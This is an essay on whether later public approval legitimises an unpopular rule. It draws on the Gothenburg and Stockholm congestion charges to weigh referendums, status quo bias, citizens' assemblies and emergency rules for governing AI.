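In 2009, a small group of national, regional and city representatives negotiated Gothenburg's congestion charge as part of a package of roads and railways. Börjesson and Kristoffersson describe the talks as informal, closed and hurried, with no public involvement. The following year, a new party that campaigned solely against the charge won seats on the city council.

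A local tabloid then organised a petition for a referendum, and 57,000 of the city's roughly 500,000 residents signed it. The council agreed in September 2013, eight months after the charge began, although several parties opposed holding a vote. A year later a majority voted to end the charge, but the governing coalition, led by the Social Democrats, kept it.

The council could defend keeping the charge. The referendum was consultative, and elected representatives had approved the charge with broad support. The charge was also due to provide €1.4 billion of a €3.4 billion package, so abolishing it would have left a large gap. City residents paid only about a third of that money, so most of it came from people who had no vote in the referendum.

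But the council had committed the money before asking anyone, so the commitment is a weak reason for overriding the answer. All the established parties in the city also backed the charge, so voters could not remove it by switching between them. Hysing (2015), in *Citizen participation or representative government*, found that the city had relied on its council majority while neglecting or opposing public consultation and a referendum. He concluded that this made decisive action possible but might undermine trust in democratic institutions.

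Hysing and Isaksson (2015), in *Building acceptance for congestion charges*, compared the two cities and cited the use of referendums as one reason their levels of acceptance differed. The cities also differed in congestion and public transport, so the comparison does not show how much the referendums mattered.

Christiansen (2018), in *Public support of transport policy instruments, perceived transport quality*, analysed a survey of 3,072 people in the Norwegian cities of Oslo, Bergen and Trondheim. Opponents of road tolls were less satisfied with how local democracy worked. The tolls may have reduced their satisfaction, or people who already distrusted local politicians may have been more likely to oppose the tolls.

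### Does a fair process matter once a rule is running?

If people soon forgot how a rule was made, a government could use an unfair or closed process without losing much support in the long run. Researchers tested a version of this idea in Gothenburg by surveying people about a congestion charge in June and December 2012, before it began, and again in May 2013. Respondents rated how democratic, open and fair the decision-making had been. The researchers expected those ratings to affect support mainly before the charge began. They also expected general trust in political institutions to matter less after that, and trust in the bodies running the charge to matter more.

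In the clearest result, acceptance rose most among people who thought the environment had improved or who found the system fairer than they had expected, and fell significantly among those who saw no improvement or found it less fair. Some of the causation may run the other way, since people who come to like a charge may start to call it fair. The result is compatible with the finding that benefits explained none of Gothenburg's overall rise, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises can cancel out in an average.

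A later study, *The evolution of public policy attitudes* (Jagers, Matti and Nordblom, 2019), addresses the question about process more directly by following a panel of people through three phases of the Gothenburg charge. Support in one phase depended on legitimacy in that phase and in earlier ones. Experience therefore does not erase the effect of a bad start, and a government that counts on it to do so is probably expecting too much.

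### The case for asking people afterwards

People are bad at predicting how an unfamiliar rule will affect them. Stockholm's drivers did not notice most of the change in their own driving, so they could hardly have predicted it. Voting after a trial rather than before it lets people use what they have learned instead of guessing.

When a trial ends in a vote, people also don't have to trust the government's forecast that they will approve of the rule, because they can vote against it if they disapprove. This argument applies only when the rule is temporary and the government will respect the decision at the end. Gothenburg's council could not use it, since it introduced the charge without planning a vote and then disregarded the result when one was held.

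Elected governments pass many unpopular measures without asking for approval before or after. Few taxes would exist if each needed majority support. According to *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, Bergen's rush-hour charge passed the city council, the county council and the national parliament by comfortable majorities. Public opinion of the charge did not improve after it started. If the charge was legitimate, its legitimacy came from those votes and from the public's chance to elect someone else, not from later approval.

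### What later approval can hide

Status quo bias would raise support for a bad rule as well as a good one. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, an option gains about 17 points by being in place. Applying these equations to a poll result gives a rough estimate of neutral support, the share of people who would choose the rule if nothing were in place yet.

| Survey | Charge running? | Support, "don't know" excluded | Implied neutral support |
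|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 2005 | No | 34% | 41% |
| Stockholm, 2011 | Yes | 68% | 61% |
| Gothenburg, 2012 | No | 33% | 40% |
| Gothenburg, 2013 | Yes | 50% | 40% |

On these figures, the bias could explain all of the rise in support in Gothenburg, but Stockholm's residents really did become more supportive of the charge. A rule already in force would need about 59% support before anyone could infer that most people would choose it if it were new.

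In Stockholm's referendum, 53% voted for the congestion charge. That result implies that support without status quo bias would have been 64% if voters saw roads without the charge as the status quo, but only 43% if they had come to see the charge as normal. These estimates are rough illustrations.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people object to changing something in one direction and would also object to changing it in the opposite direction, they need to explain why the present level is best. Without a good explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord accept some explanations, such as the burden of making a change or the risk of an unfamiliar one.

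In the 2009 Stockholm poll, 56% wanted the price of the charge to stay the same. Under the test, they would have to explain why it should be neither higher nor lower. A legislature could likewise ask people who approve of an identity check covering five risky AI capabilities why it shouldn't cover three or ten. An answer based on what each capability can do would be better evidence for the rule than an answer that they are used to it.

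Later approval is evidence that a rule is good only if good rules win approval more often than bad ones. Suppose a new rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and 80% of good rules eventually win approval. If 60% of bad rules do too, approval raises the probability that the new rule is good from 50% to 57%. If only 20% of bad rules win approval, the probability rises to 80%.

In Gothenburg, people who felt let down by the congestion charge turned against it, so approval there partly reflected how well the charge worked. People cannot see whether a rule against rare AI disasters works, so a useless rule might win their approval almost as often as an effective one.

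A related objection comes from the political theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can have. A driver who can't avoid the charge may stop wanting free roads, and her contentment would then be little evidence of whether the charge was good for her. In Stockholm, more than half of those who became more positive said they had not changed their minds, which is consistent with people adjusting their preferences without noticing.

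Elster distinguishes learned preferences from adapted ones. A learned preference should survive when the old option comes back, whereas an adapted one may disappear. Events in Stockholm came close to testing this, because the roads became free again at the end of July 2006 and voters still approved the charge in September. That suggests learning, although seven weeks is a short time and voters knew the charge might return.

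The objection is more serious for limits on AI. Drivers remembered the roads before the charge, but people who had never used a more powerful model would not know what they had missed during a pause. If they were content after a year, it might be only because they had nothing to compare their situation with.

Approval can also mean little more than tolerance. In *How to generate public acceptability for carbon taxes*, a draft chapter of a United Nations handbook, Jagers, Harring and Matti (2021) distinguish passive acceptance from support, which includes a readiness to act. They think passive acceptance is probably enough for a government that wants to avoid protests. But avoiding protests is a lower standard than legitimacy, and they also question, on democratic grounds, whether governments should introduce measures that the public does not accept.

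It is also unclear when approval should be measured. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Stockholm and Gothenburg rose after the charges began, then fell slightly after the authorities revised them. A government that justifies a rule by its approval in the second year should have to explain why a drop in approval by the fifth year would not matter.

### Who should decide on AI safety rules

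Most AI safety rules that pollsters have asked about already have majority support, so they do not need later approval to justify them. The problem arises for less popular measures, such as a pause or a broad duty to report users' chats, and when people like the idea of a rule but distrust whoever wrote it.

That distrust is common. In Verasight's survey, 43% of US adults thought that the rules AI companies propose mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Excluding the third who did not know enough to say, 64% thought the rules mainly benefit the companies. When the government and companies disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the companies, and 35% were unsure.

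Voluntary accords are the weakest source of legitimacy for an unpopular measure. Companies can agree to one quickly, which is useful while a legislature is still debating, but they can consent only for themselves. If an accord led every major chatbot company to require identification, users would have to show it without having elected anyone who agreed to the rule.

Legislation gives people a public debate and representatives they can replace. Companies can still contribute technical knowledge, but legislators should publish the companies' proposals and explain what they accepted. But if all the main parties agree on an AI rule, an election gives its opponents little chance to end it, as the Gothenburg case shows.

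A referendum avoids that problem, but it suits few AI rules. Voters who have used identity checks for a year can decide whether to keep them, though they are much less able to choose between technical standards for testing models. Who gets to vote also matters, as it did in Stockholm. One state's rule could delay a model for users everywhere, and a dangerous model could harm people far beyond the place that voted to allow it.

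Unlike elections and polls, citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. In 2019, two English juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether it matters more for AI systems to be accurate or to explain their decisions. Most jurors put accuracy first in medical cases, but they valued explanations more in hiring and criminal justice. People can evidently reach different answers for different uses of AI, which a single polling question would miss.

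A citizens' assembly has little influence if it meets after the main decisions. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, 60 randomly selected people there discussed AI over three weekends, but negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act the previous December. When a company organises public deliberation, it keeps control of the outcome. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results but had no obligation to use them in its products.

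These projects provide little evidence on whether people outside an assembly would accept an unpopular rule because the assembly had recommended it. An assembly is better suited to helping set the terms of a trial, such as what would count as failure, than to making the final decision. A legislature could authorise the trial, and voters or their representatives could decide afterwards whether to keep the rule.

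Even that arrangement may not produce approval. Jagers, Harring and Matti caution that trials have been shown to help where local benefits are evident, such as cleaner air and emptier roads, but that there is less evidence where the benefits are mainly global. They suggest starting with a low carbon tax and raising it gradually and openly. A law on identity checks could likewise state the conditions for extending them from the start.

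### When harm could come before a vote

A trial followed by a vote makes sense only if the decision can wait. Suppose a government has good evidence that a new model could help someone cause mass deaths within months. People could be killed before they had a chance to vote. The danger gives the government a strong case for acting first, and that case would be just as strong if polls suggested people would never come to like the rule.

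But a government can easily claim an emergency, and a year without a disaster would not show that the claim was right. A legislature can reduce the risk of abuse by deciding in advance who may impose an emergency rule and on what evidence. The rule should have a sunset clause, and independent experts should see the evidence even if the public cannot. Ending the rule could expose people to the danger again, so legislators need to vote on renewal well before the rule expires.

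Some rules cannot be fully undone. If a law requiring companies to collect identity documents lapses, the documents that thieves have already copied cannot be recovered. A rule is also harder to reverse when other projects rely on its revenue, as in Gothenburg, where the congestion charge was already paying for a rail tunnel. A government that promises a vote at the end of a trial should not let anyone build a permanent system that depends on the result before the vote is held.

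Leaving AI unregulated can have irreversible effects too. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and no later vote can undo the release, even if the model proves dangerous. A temporary ban on publication deprives researchers and businesses of the model while it lasts, but voters who later judge that loss too great can end the ban.
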